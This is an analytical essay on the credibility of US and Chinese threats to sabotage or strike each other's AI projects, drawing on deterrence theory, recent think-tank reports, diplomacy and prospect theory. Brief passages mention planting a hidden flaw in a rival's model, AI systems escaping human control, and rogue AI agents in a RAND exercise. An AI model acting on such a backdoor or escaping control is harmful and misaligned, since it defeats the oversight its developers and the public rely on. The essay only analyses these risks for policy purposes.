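# Credibility of threats to attack a rival's AI development

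## The threat to attack a rival's AI project, and what makes a threat credible

Some strategists argue that the United States and China can deter each other from building a dominant AI by threatening to attack the projects that would produce it. The attack might be malware that spoils a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or a missile fired at a data centre. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence and has the same problem, which occupied Cold War strategists for decades: a threat works only if the other side believes it.

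The best-known version of this threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. They argue that a state that built and controlled such a system might gain a "strategic monopoly", for instance by finding every enemy submarine or building an effective missile defence. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Either prospect would make rivals fear for their survival, and they would sabotage the project, which the three consider relatively easy to do. Knowing this, no great power would try to build superintelligence.

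In an earlier proposal, published in *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the parties to an international moratorium on frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM does not require a treaty between the rivals.

### A forecast and a piece of advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that attacks will follow if anyone makes a bid for dominance, because MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI powers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also reads the argument as a prediction that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. The paper also advises states to keep the arrangement stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see into them.

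The forecast and the advice need different evidence. If the forecast is right, the threat is already credible and the advice is mostly about keeping it that way. If leaders would hesitate, the advice amounts to telling states to make a threat they might not carry out, and it works only if they can make that threat believable. Hendrycks and colleagues offer weaker support for the forecast than the word "already" suggests. They write that leaders "may" turn to preventive attack (force used now to stop a rival becoming more dangerous later), and their two nuclear precedents, Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, did not lead to attacks.

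### Capability and will

A threat is credible when the target, the state whose project is under threat, believes that the threatener can carry it out and would. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls these two parts capability and will. Capability is the technical means. Will is the resolve to use them despite what the response costs the threatener itself. The essay places both in a list of seven conditions for successful deterrence:

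1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can monitor the red line.
3. The threatener can communicate it clearly.
4. The threatener's capability is credible.
5. So is its will.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Capability affects a leader's will to attack, because a leader is less likely to order a strike that probably won't work. MIRI is pessimistic about the chances of success, because developers track a training run closely and can go back to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware may be spread over many sites and operators. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese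 teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. These were only a handful of games, as the essay acknowledges, and the players risked nothing. But if an attack would delay a rival by only a few months, a leader has to weigh that delay against the danger of war.

### Schelling's problem

Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) became the standard account of threats, showed why having weapons is not enough to make a threat credible. In an invented example, the threatener loses nothing if the rival holds back, 40 if the rival builds its AI unopposed, and 60 if the threatener strikes and the rival retaliates. Before the rival has moved, the threatener loses nothing by threatening, and the threat might work. Once the rival goes ahead, though, the threatener is better off accepting the loss of 40 than striking.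 The rival can work this out too, so it goes ahead, and the threat fails however many missiles the threatener has.

Schelling argued that the threatener must bind itself in advance, so that backing down later would be either worse for it than striking or impossible. Such a step is called a commitment device.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to convey resolve in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). One is to tie hands, which means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if he makes the threat and then doesn't act on it. The usual example is the political penalty at home for breaking a public promise. Suppose this penalty adds 25 to the loss from backing down, bringing it to 65. The loss from striking is still 60, so the leader would strike, and a target that knows this is deterred.

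A leader can instead sink costs by spending heavily up front, for example on mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not he strikes, so spending it doesn't change his later choice, but it can show that he is resolute. Imagine a second threatener that would lose 100 if the rival succeeded. It would lose only 60 by striking, so it would strike if it had to, and it would spend up to 60 to deter the rival without a fight. The first threatener would give in and lose 40, so successful deterrence is worth only 40 to it. Only the second, resolute state would therefore spend 50, so an outlay of that size distinguishes it from the first.

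In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Tying hands does the leader no harm if the target gives way, but if the target doesn't, the leader has to fight a war he would otherwise have avoided. Leaders in the model also never bluff, which Fearon treated as a puzzle because real leaders sometimes do.

Sinking costs seems to be the weaker way to make a threat against an AI project credible. A great power owns bombers and cyber units anyway, so buying more of them is weak evidence of whether it would use them on a data centre. Secret preparations add no credibility, because the target cannot see the spending.

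### Denial, punishment and compellence

How serious Schelling's problem is depends on the purpose of the attack. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the unwanted action fail, here by wrecking the AI project itself. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, so that the target would end up worse off even if its project succeeded. When the time comes to decide whether to strike, the threatener has a reason to go ahead if the attack would stop or at least slow the dangerous project. If the attack would only punish, the threatener would gain nothing and face retaliation, so it would be more tempted to let the matter drop.

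MAIM begins as a strategy of denial, but MIRI argues that it cannot remain one. If sabotage merely delays a project that might bring permanent dominance, a determined state will accept the delay, and the threatener will have to add attacks on other targets to do enough harm to deter it. That would push MAIM towards a less credible kind of threat. The essay allows, however, that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop some of them even where the expected gain favours continuing.

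Schelling drew a second distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966), between deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something, and compellence, which uses a threat to make a rival stop or reverse something already under way. To deter, the threatener announces a line and waits for the rival to move. To compel, it has to set a deadline and start acting, or keep up some pressure, until the rival changes course. The rival also has to back down visibly, after it has already spent the money. Strategists generally consider compellence harder for these reasons.

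Frontier AI development is already under way, so a state can't deter a rival from starting it. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks instead puts the red line at an intelligence recursion, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Launching such a fleet would be a new act, which a state could try to deter. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI doubts both, and adds that automation may approach the line gradually, without any single step that justifies an attack. Moving the line earlier, to the training of models that could do such research, would change the demand to "stop what your companies are doing", which is compellence.

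*Superintelligence Strategy* also expects the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand access to a rival's data centres for inspections. This demand is compellent too, and MIRI also finds it circular, because the threatening state needs that access to know when its red line has been crossed.

### What each kind of attack costs the attacker

Covert sabotage is the least risky option for the attacker, since a target that can't trace the attack can't easily retaliate. But the need for secrecy makes it awkward to use as a threat. The threatener can't show the weapon in advance, because the target would fix the vulnerability, and can't claim the attack afterwards without giving up deniability. A leader might well order sabotage, as the players in those tabletop exercises did, but the target doubts that it would have much effect.

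An attacker that carries out a cyberattack openly gives up deniability and invites cyberattacks on its own data centres, but the attack probably still falls short of war. According to a report discussed below, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

A kinetic strike, with missiles, bombs or drones, would kill people on the soil of what may be a nuclear-armed state. The attacker could not deny it and would have to expect missiles in return. Whether a leader would think any AI project worth that is a separate question. The pattern so far is a problem for MAIM, because the attacks a leader would most readily order are the ones a determined rival could best withstand.

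Hendrycks and colleagues propose two partial remedies. One is an escalation ladder, which starts with small covert attacks and moves to more severe ones. MIRI thinks this may help when a state's willingness to attack is in doubt, because each step shows determination and gives the target another chance to stop. The other is building data centres away from cities, which lowers the death toll of a strike and so makes it easier to order. But each state would have to make its own most valuable projects easier to bomb, and it isn't obvious why a state would agree to that.

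### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

The public argument over such attacks intensified in the late summer of 2026. On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would then face, without predicting when AGI will arrive. One of its nine recommendations is that American policymakers run a "scenario exercise" to work out at what point, and by what means, they might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. Another is to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI.

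The body of the report does discuss attacks. The passages in TechRadar range from infiltration and cyberattacks against "the leading state's AGI systems", which could refer to either country, to kinetic attacks, which the report calls the most dangerous option, with the most escalation risk. TechRadar's headline presented this as a call to bomb. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise presented it as a proposal for strikes.

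At an online event on 3 September, the lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, went somewhat further than the written recommendation. He said that US agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also conceded that the options risked military escalation. His advice implies that, as far as he knows, the agencies have not yet begun this preparation.

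The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, replied that talk of force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons and said that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. A Chinese news site, 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported the charge that the idea was utterly reckless and would turn a technological contest into a shooting war. Neither reaction shows how credible Chinese leaders would find a real American threat. The Global Times dismissed the strikes as fantasy but warned in the same piece that they could one day become policy.

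### What governments have said

Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have declared that it would attack the other's AI projects to stop AGI or superintelligence. That warning is some evidence that the US government has not, since a newspaper looking for American belligerence would surely have cited a government threat if it had one, rather than a think tank.

Iran has threatened to punish American military action by attacking valuable AI data centres, but it does not ask anyone to stop building AI. On 3 April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate site with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States struck Iranian power plants. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top national security official, threatened American-built data centres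 in the region if President Trump resumed military action. Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do damage on the scale he described. But Iran has fired on its neighbours this year, and the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates are reconsidering how and where to build a 5-gigawatt project.

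Official communication between Washington and Beijing has been diplomatic. Their teams held a first exchange on AI in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Days later, the two governments issued nearly matching statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announcing a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because Trump prefers the term.

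玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed agenda items in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that included common grades of risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and the inclusion of more countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, added the testing of advanced models before release, in remarks quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of these items concerns attacks on AI projects or a level of AI that either side would not tolerate. However, a shared definition of serious loss of control might one day help a state declare a red line, and a channel for reporting incidents might keep an accident from looking like sabotage.

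Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but the only source for that date is *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), and it is unconfirmed whether the teams met that day. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

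## Whether leaders would judge a rival's AI project worth a war

A leader thinking of attacking a rival's AI project has two dangers to compare. If he leaves the project alone, the rival may gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of what it has built. If he attacks, he may start a war. A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, captures the comparison. He should strike if

q × d × L > e × W + c

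where

- q is the chance, as he sees it, that the project ends in a decisive loss for his country
- d is the share of that chance that a strike would remove
- L is how bad the loss would be
- e is the chance that the strike leads to a major war
- W is what that war would cost
- c is everything else he would pay, such as lost trade or retaliation short of war.

Anyone who orders an attack is making a judgment about each of these numbers, even though no president would actually fill them in. Suppose c is 2 and L and W are both 100, so that permanently losing the AI contest is as bad as a major war.

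| Leader | q | d | e | Loss avoided | Cost of striking | Strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 12 | No |
| Convinced | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 35 | 12 | Yes |
| Convinced, but expects escalation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35 | 42 | No |

The convinced leader no longer favors attacking once he puts the chance of war above about one in three. Even a leader who was certain that the project would ruin his country (q = 1) would lose more than he gained from an attack that removed only a tenth of the danger. He would gain 10 and, even at the lower risk of war, lose 12.

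### Which beliefs make an attack likeliest

Political scientists have long studied preventive war, and the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied that work to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the main points of a retitled version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The pressure to attack depends on how the leader expects the balance of power to shift (q and L above), how well the available attacks would work (d), and how much the attacker would lose by using them (e, W and c). It also depends on whether the leader thinks conflict with this rival is coming anyway.

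Because of that last variable, e should count only the war risk that the strike adds. The leader in the bottom row of the table thinks a strike would bring a 0.4 chance of war. If he already put the chance at 0.3 without a strike, attacking adds only 0.1, so the cost falls from 42 to 12 and he strikes after all. Delaney similarly argues that a Chinese attack on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

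Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is even greater if they expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to fight.

Those beliefs are not enough. The leader must also expect the rival to use its advantage to destroy his country, and believe that force would prevent this without starting a general war that would also destroy it. The two write that only then might he "roll the iron dice". A leader could easily hold some of these beliefs without the others, which fits their conclusion that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

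*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the retitled version, also concludes in its abstract that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and no longer has to guess at q. The conclusion is awkward for MAIM, which relies on states attacking before anyone has a monopoly.

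Clark concludes that advisers who persuade a leader that AGI will transform the world also give him a reason to attack whoever is about to build it. But keeping leaders ignorant isn't obviously safer, since a leader who first learned the stakes in a crisis would have less time to look for alternatives.

### Whether the loss would be decisive

Experts probably disagree more about L than about any other variable. James Fearon, whose model of tied hands and sunk costs was discussed above, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to end a state's vulnerability to nuclear attack. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

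Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Even if AGI made the American economy several times larger, the United States still could not invade a nuclear-armed country. Fearon writes that AGI would change this only if it provided either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

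A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner probably could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack on the enemy's command network would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would need to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government.

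The defence would face similar trouble, because it would have to stop both missiles that change course unpredictably and bombs that arrive by other routes, such as smuggled devices or underwater drones. He notes that Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, take the opposite view, arguing that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think this state's ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any particular weapon, and that its lead could become overwhelming soon after it automated its AI research.

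The disagreement is largely about how much time the defender has. In Fearon's account, the defender sees the threat growing and builds countermeasures, while in Hendrycks and Khoja's it is overtaken before it can respond. Fearon's argument seems stronger where a large, well-hidden arsenal already exists. The attacker has to stop nearly every warhead, since a few surviving ones are enough for the defender, and even brilliant designs become weapons only after manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defence, drones and cyberweapons, but they don't explain how any of these would find every submarine.

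Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could have unlimited powers. If AGI might do anything that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy every AGI project, including those at home, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. An argument with that conclusion doesn't help a leader decide which foreign project to bomb.

If the convinced leader in the table accepted Fearon's reasoning and cut L from 100 to 30, the gain from striking would drop from 35 to 10.5, just below the cost of 12. The cost would not change, because the target's nuclear weapons would make a war over the strike just as dangerous.

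His argument doesn't rule out every loss, though. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent than survival, and says better targeting might help in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. That is a large gap, because a nuclear arsenal can't deter a system that has escaped human control. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a state's allies would have grounds for alarm if it let AI design its own successors with little supervision. A leader who feared this would put L very high whatever he thought about submarines. But if his own country were running similar projects, bombing the rival's would remove only part of the danger.

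### Whether leaders would see the stakes in time

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that deterrence depends less on the real pace and consequences of AI progress than on what decision-makers expect them to be. Chinese leaders who feared that the United States was about to acquire a disarming first strike might attack even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible. Sarah Kreps, a third contributor, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives, when neither side can tell how far along the other is.

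Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think that leaders may well make the opposite mistake and fail to react to a project that really is dangerous. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, and their paper *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that MAIM needs this to change. To risk a war, a leader would also need to be highly confident that superintelligence would be decisive and that his own country wouldn't catch up. When the two wrote, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, a gap that gives a leader little cause for panic. Delaney writes elsewhere that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

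Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services don't need to be convinced of any of this to get ready. Spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of their job even when the stakes are low. They say many American analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and we should assume Chinese analysts do too. As for what counts as normal, they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

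This answers only part of the objection. An intelligence agency can prepare malware for a data centre without anyone senior believing that the data centre threatens the nation. But a leader must decide whether to use the malware, or missiles, and that leader may have first heard about superintelligence that month. Norms do change, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but the comparison with 1930 gives little reason to expect them to change quickly. Mutual assured destruction became accepted only after two cities had been destroyed and both superpowers had built large arsenals.

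The public statements of 2026 do not show that either the American or the Chinese leadership believes a rival's AI would leave its country helpless. The two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks as well as its benefits, and Trump adopted the phrase "super intelligence", but he could use the phrase without holding that belief. A leader who did hold it might keep quiet to avoid encouraging the rival to hurry.

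The speed of AI progress also matters. Delaney argues that a very sudden advance would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. In between, if the transition takes months to years, China probably has time to notice and respond. But evidence of danger tends to build up as an attack becomes less useful, because by then the developer may have copied its best model to other sites or begun protecting its data centres. So the period when q and d are both high could be quite short.

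### What an attack would achieve, and what it would risk

Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. Cyberattacks are the least severe, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, then a campaign to assassinate leading researchers, then conventional missile strikes. The most severe are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country. He expects China to be much less willing to attack at each higher level.

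More severe attacks generally remove more of the danger and carry more risk of war, so d and e tend to rise together. How far d can rise is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney answer that the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Delaney suggests that China could do subtler damage by planting a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claiming to have planted one, because the US military might then be afraid to rely on the model for anything important.

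As for e, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even the lower steps are not perfectly safe. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if the attack had to be a missile strike. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the United States might see an attack on a data centre as the start of a larger attack. An explicit American promise to retaliate would raise e further.

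Mueller warns that a state has little reason to hold back from an attack with almost no downside, even when success is very unlikely. Consider the sceptical leader from the table, who puts q at 0.2. A cyberattack that removed just 5% of the danger would be worth 1 to him. If it carried a 0.5% chance of war and other losses of 0.2, his total expected loss would be 0.7, so he would order the attack despite his scepticism about superintelligence.

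Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step, with China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast.

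These are one analyst's judgements, and he multiplies them as though they were largely independent, even though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate. Still, the first two figures imply a 42% chance of Chinese attacks that make a real difference, which seems hard to reconcile with the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash find. Much of the gap may arise because Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, which he thinks are much more likely than missile strikes. China could sabotage American projects for years without the two countries going to war.

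### Games and models

RAND has also studied the contest with game theory. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by acting against the other, whatever its rival does, so both end up worse off than if they had held back. Root finds that the two countries sabotage each other in equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

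In a made-up example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because a country gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival sabotages. So both sabotage and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

If we add a risk of escalation that lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1.5, sabotage yields 2.5 against a rival that holds back and 0.5 against one that sabotages. Holding back yields 3 and 1 respectively, so both countries hold back. The conclusion is reversed by that 1.5, which is the same quantity as the earlier e × W. A model like this can't show that Washington and Beijing face the payoffs it assumes.

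Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, in that order, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal in the next round. Repetition would help less if one side could win outright, because the winner would not face punishment in a later round. The last version includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intended. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation on stopping the spread of the technology.

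In the Robot Insurgency scenario, one of the role-play exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. They had to recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. They weren't deciding whether to bomb a rival's AI project, but officials who were could face the same difficulty. If an AI system was already causing damage, they would have to work out whose it was and whether its makers intended the damage before they could sensibly choose a target.

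Such exercises can show what information people ask for and which options they overlook, but they are poor at predicting how often a real leader would attack. The players lose nothing if their war goes badly, and whoever writes the scenario has to decide in advance how powerful the AI is, which real leaders would be arguing about. The same caution applies to the games that MIRI describes, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other. The results of those games fit Root's equilibrium, but it would be a mistake to treat the two as independent measurements of what governments will do.

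### Cheaper ways to meet the danger

The inequality compares striking only with doing nothing, but a leader has other options, the most obvious being to steal the model. For the convinced leader in the table, a strike brings a benefit of 35 and losses of 12, for a net gain of 23. Suppose theft would remove only 40% of the danger, compared with 50% for the strike, but would bring total losses of just 3. Its benefit would be 28 and its net gain 25, so theft would be the better choice even though the strike also passes the test.

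Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and trust that China would put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could effectively control and use an AGI that a private company had built. An attack would then destroy work that China hoped to copy. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, said theft is arguably a form of attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and Delaney notes that China might have too little computing power to compete even with identical models.

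Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, better security at AI companies would have a drawback that its advocates rarely mention, because it would make force look more attractive to states that had been relying on theft.

A leader can also try to win the race himself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that, on those same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because the rival has every reason to fear the leader's project too. Racing may lower the leader's own q, but it raises the rival's.

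A state could also make a rival's success less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military uses of AI as they appear, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. They compare this to Cold War developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. A more resilient industry lowers d for anyone thinking of attacking the United States. Countermeasures lower L for American leaders, who would then have less reason to attack anyone else. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war, and combines it with mutual restraint and assurance.

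But resilience is expensive. Mueller observes that a state pays for most of it in advance, and that an enemy can still attack whatever is left unprotected. Building resilience also goes against the advice of MAIM's supporters, who want states to avoid hardening their projects and to keep them visible to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic.

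Both sides of that dispute could be partly right. If the target builds bunkers that protect its data centres well enough to cut d from 0.5 to 0.15, the convinced leader would gain only 10.5 from striking and lose 12, so he holds back. But if the bunkers also persuade him that the rival is making a bid for dominance, and q rises from 0.7 to 0.9, he would gain 13.5 and so he strikes. He would have an even stronger reason to strike while the rival was still building the bunkers, because he would already be alarmed and the data centres would still be exposed.

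## How fear of loss changes the decision to strike

The strike inequality assumes that a leader weighs each outcome by its size and its probability. But people who think they are about to lose something often take risks they would otherwise refuse. A leader who believed that his country was about to lose its place in the world to a rival's AI might therefore attack even though the expected harm from attacking was greater than the harm from not attacking.

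The standard account of this behaviour is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each further unit of loss also hurts less than the one before. Losing 100 is therefore less than twice as bad as losing 50, which is why a 50% chance of losing 100 can seem better than losing 50 for certain.

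### The value function

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave the theory a formula in which a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The figures 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from 25 graduate students who made many choices between gambles and sure sums of money.

Suppose a leader can either accept a sure loss of 50 or order a strike with a 48% chance of losing nothing and a 52% chance of losing 100.

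- 50^0.88 is about 31.3, so the certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 31.3, or about −70.4.
- 100^0.88 is about 57.5, so losing 100 has a value of about −129.5, and a 52% chance of it has a value of about −67.3.

He orders the strike, although its expected loss is 52 and the alternative costs only 50.

This simplifies the 1992 theory, which also replaces each probability with a "decision weight", because people give too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. Using the published estimates, a 52% chance of loss counts as about 47%. This raises the value of the strike to about −60.4, so the leader is even more willing to gamble.

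Small chances have the opposite effect. The median student thought a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as paying $8, and a 95% chance as bad as paying $84. The students would overpay to remove a small risk but gamble to escape a nearly certain loss. A leader who resembled them would be reluctant to run a 5% risk of war to avoid a minor setback. Tversky and Kahneman add that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them, so we can't use the theory to predict how a leader would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war.

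The temptation to gamble is also weaker when the loss from waiting is uncertain. In the previous section, the convinced leader who expected escalation saw a 70% chance of disaster if he did nothing, so waiting was already a gamble. If war and defeat in the AI contest are independent and the losses from each are added together, the value function gives about −91 for waiting and −97 for striking, so he still holds back.

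### Which side is facing a loss

A trailing power that expects to be dominated is choosing among losses. It can accept a worse position than it has today, or strike and perhaps keep what it has. This is the same choice as in the worked example above, with domination as the loss of 50.

The leading power may be in the same position. Suppose its AI lead would eventually leave it 50 better off than today, and a rival demands that it halt. Halting would leave it where it is, while continuing would give it a 48% chance of getting the lead and a 52% chance of suffering an attack that leaves it 50 worse off than today. A leader who already counts the lead as his own sees halting as a sure loss of 50, so he continues. A leader who measures from today's position sees no loss in halting. He sees continuing as a bet that wins or loses 50, with a value of 0.48 × 31.3 − 0.52 × 70.4, or about −21.6, so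 he halts.

| Leader | Reference point | Value of the safe choice | Value of the gamble | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing power | Today's position | −70.4 | −67.3 | Strikes |
| Trailing power | Domination, which he already accepts | 0 | −21.6 | Holds back |
| Leading power | The lead he expects | −70.4 | −67.3 | Continues |
| Leading power | Today's position | 0 | −21.6 | Halts |

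Within each pair the possible outcomes and their probabilities are identical. Only the reference point differs, and it reverses the prediction.

The political scientist Jack Levy has argued that it is easier to deter a state from making gains than to make it accept losses or stop it from recovering what it has lost. This is one explanation for why compellence is hard. He also notes that people get used to gains faster than to losses. If the United States pulled ahead in AI, American leaders might soon treat the lead as theirs by right, while Chinese leaders still compared their position with the one they held before falling behind. Both would then be inclined to gamble. The Chinese threat to strike would be more credible than the inequality suggests, but also less likely to make the Americans stop.

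Outsiders cannot observe which reference point a leader is using, which makes a crisis harder to predict. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing, the step in which people settle how to see a choice. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, which puts their value function into Fearon's model of bargaining, examines four types of reference point that could make sense in a negotiation. Politicians may also have more than one at a time. A president could be comfortably ahead in the polls but convinced that his country was losing the AI race. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, an experiment with Dutch members of parliament, Linde and Vis asked whether politicians measure gains and losses in votes or in policy.

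A leader's speeches and answers to questions don't reliably show whether he believes his country faces an unbearable loss. A country making a threat benefits if its rival thinks the country faces such a loss, so its leaders have a reason to say so whether or not they believe it.

### Historical cases

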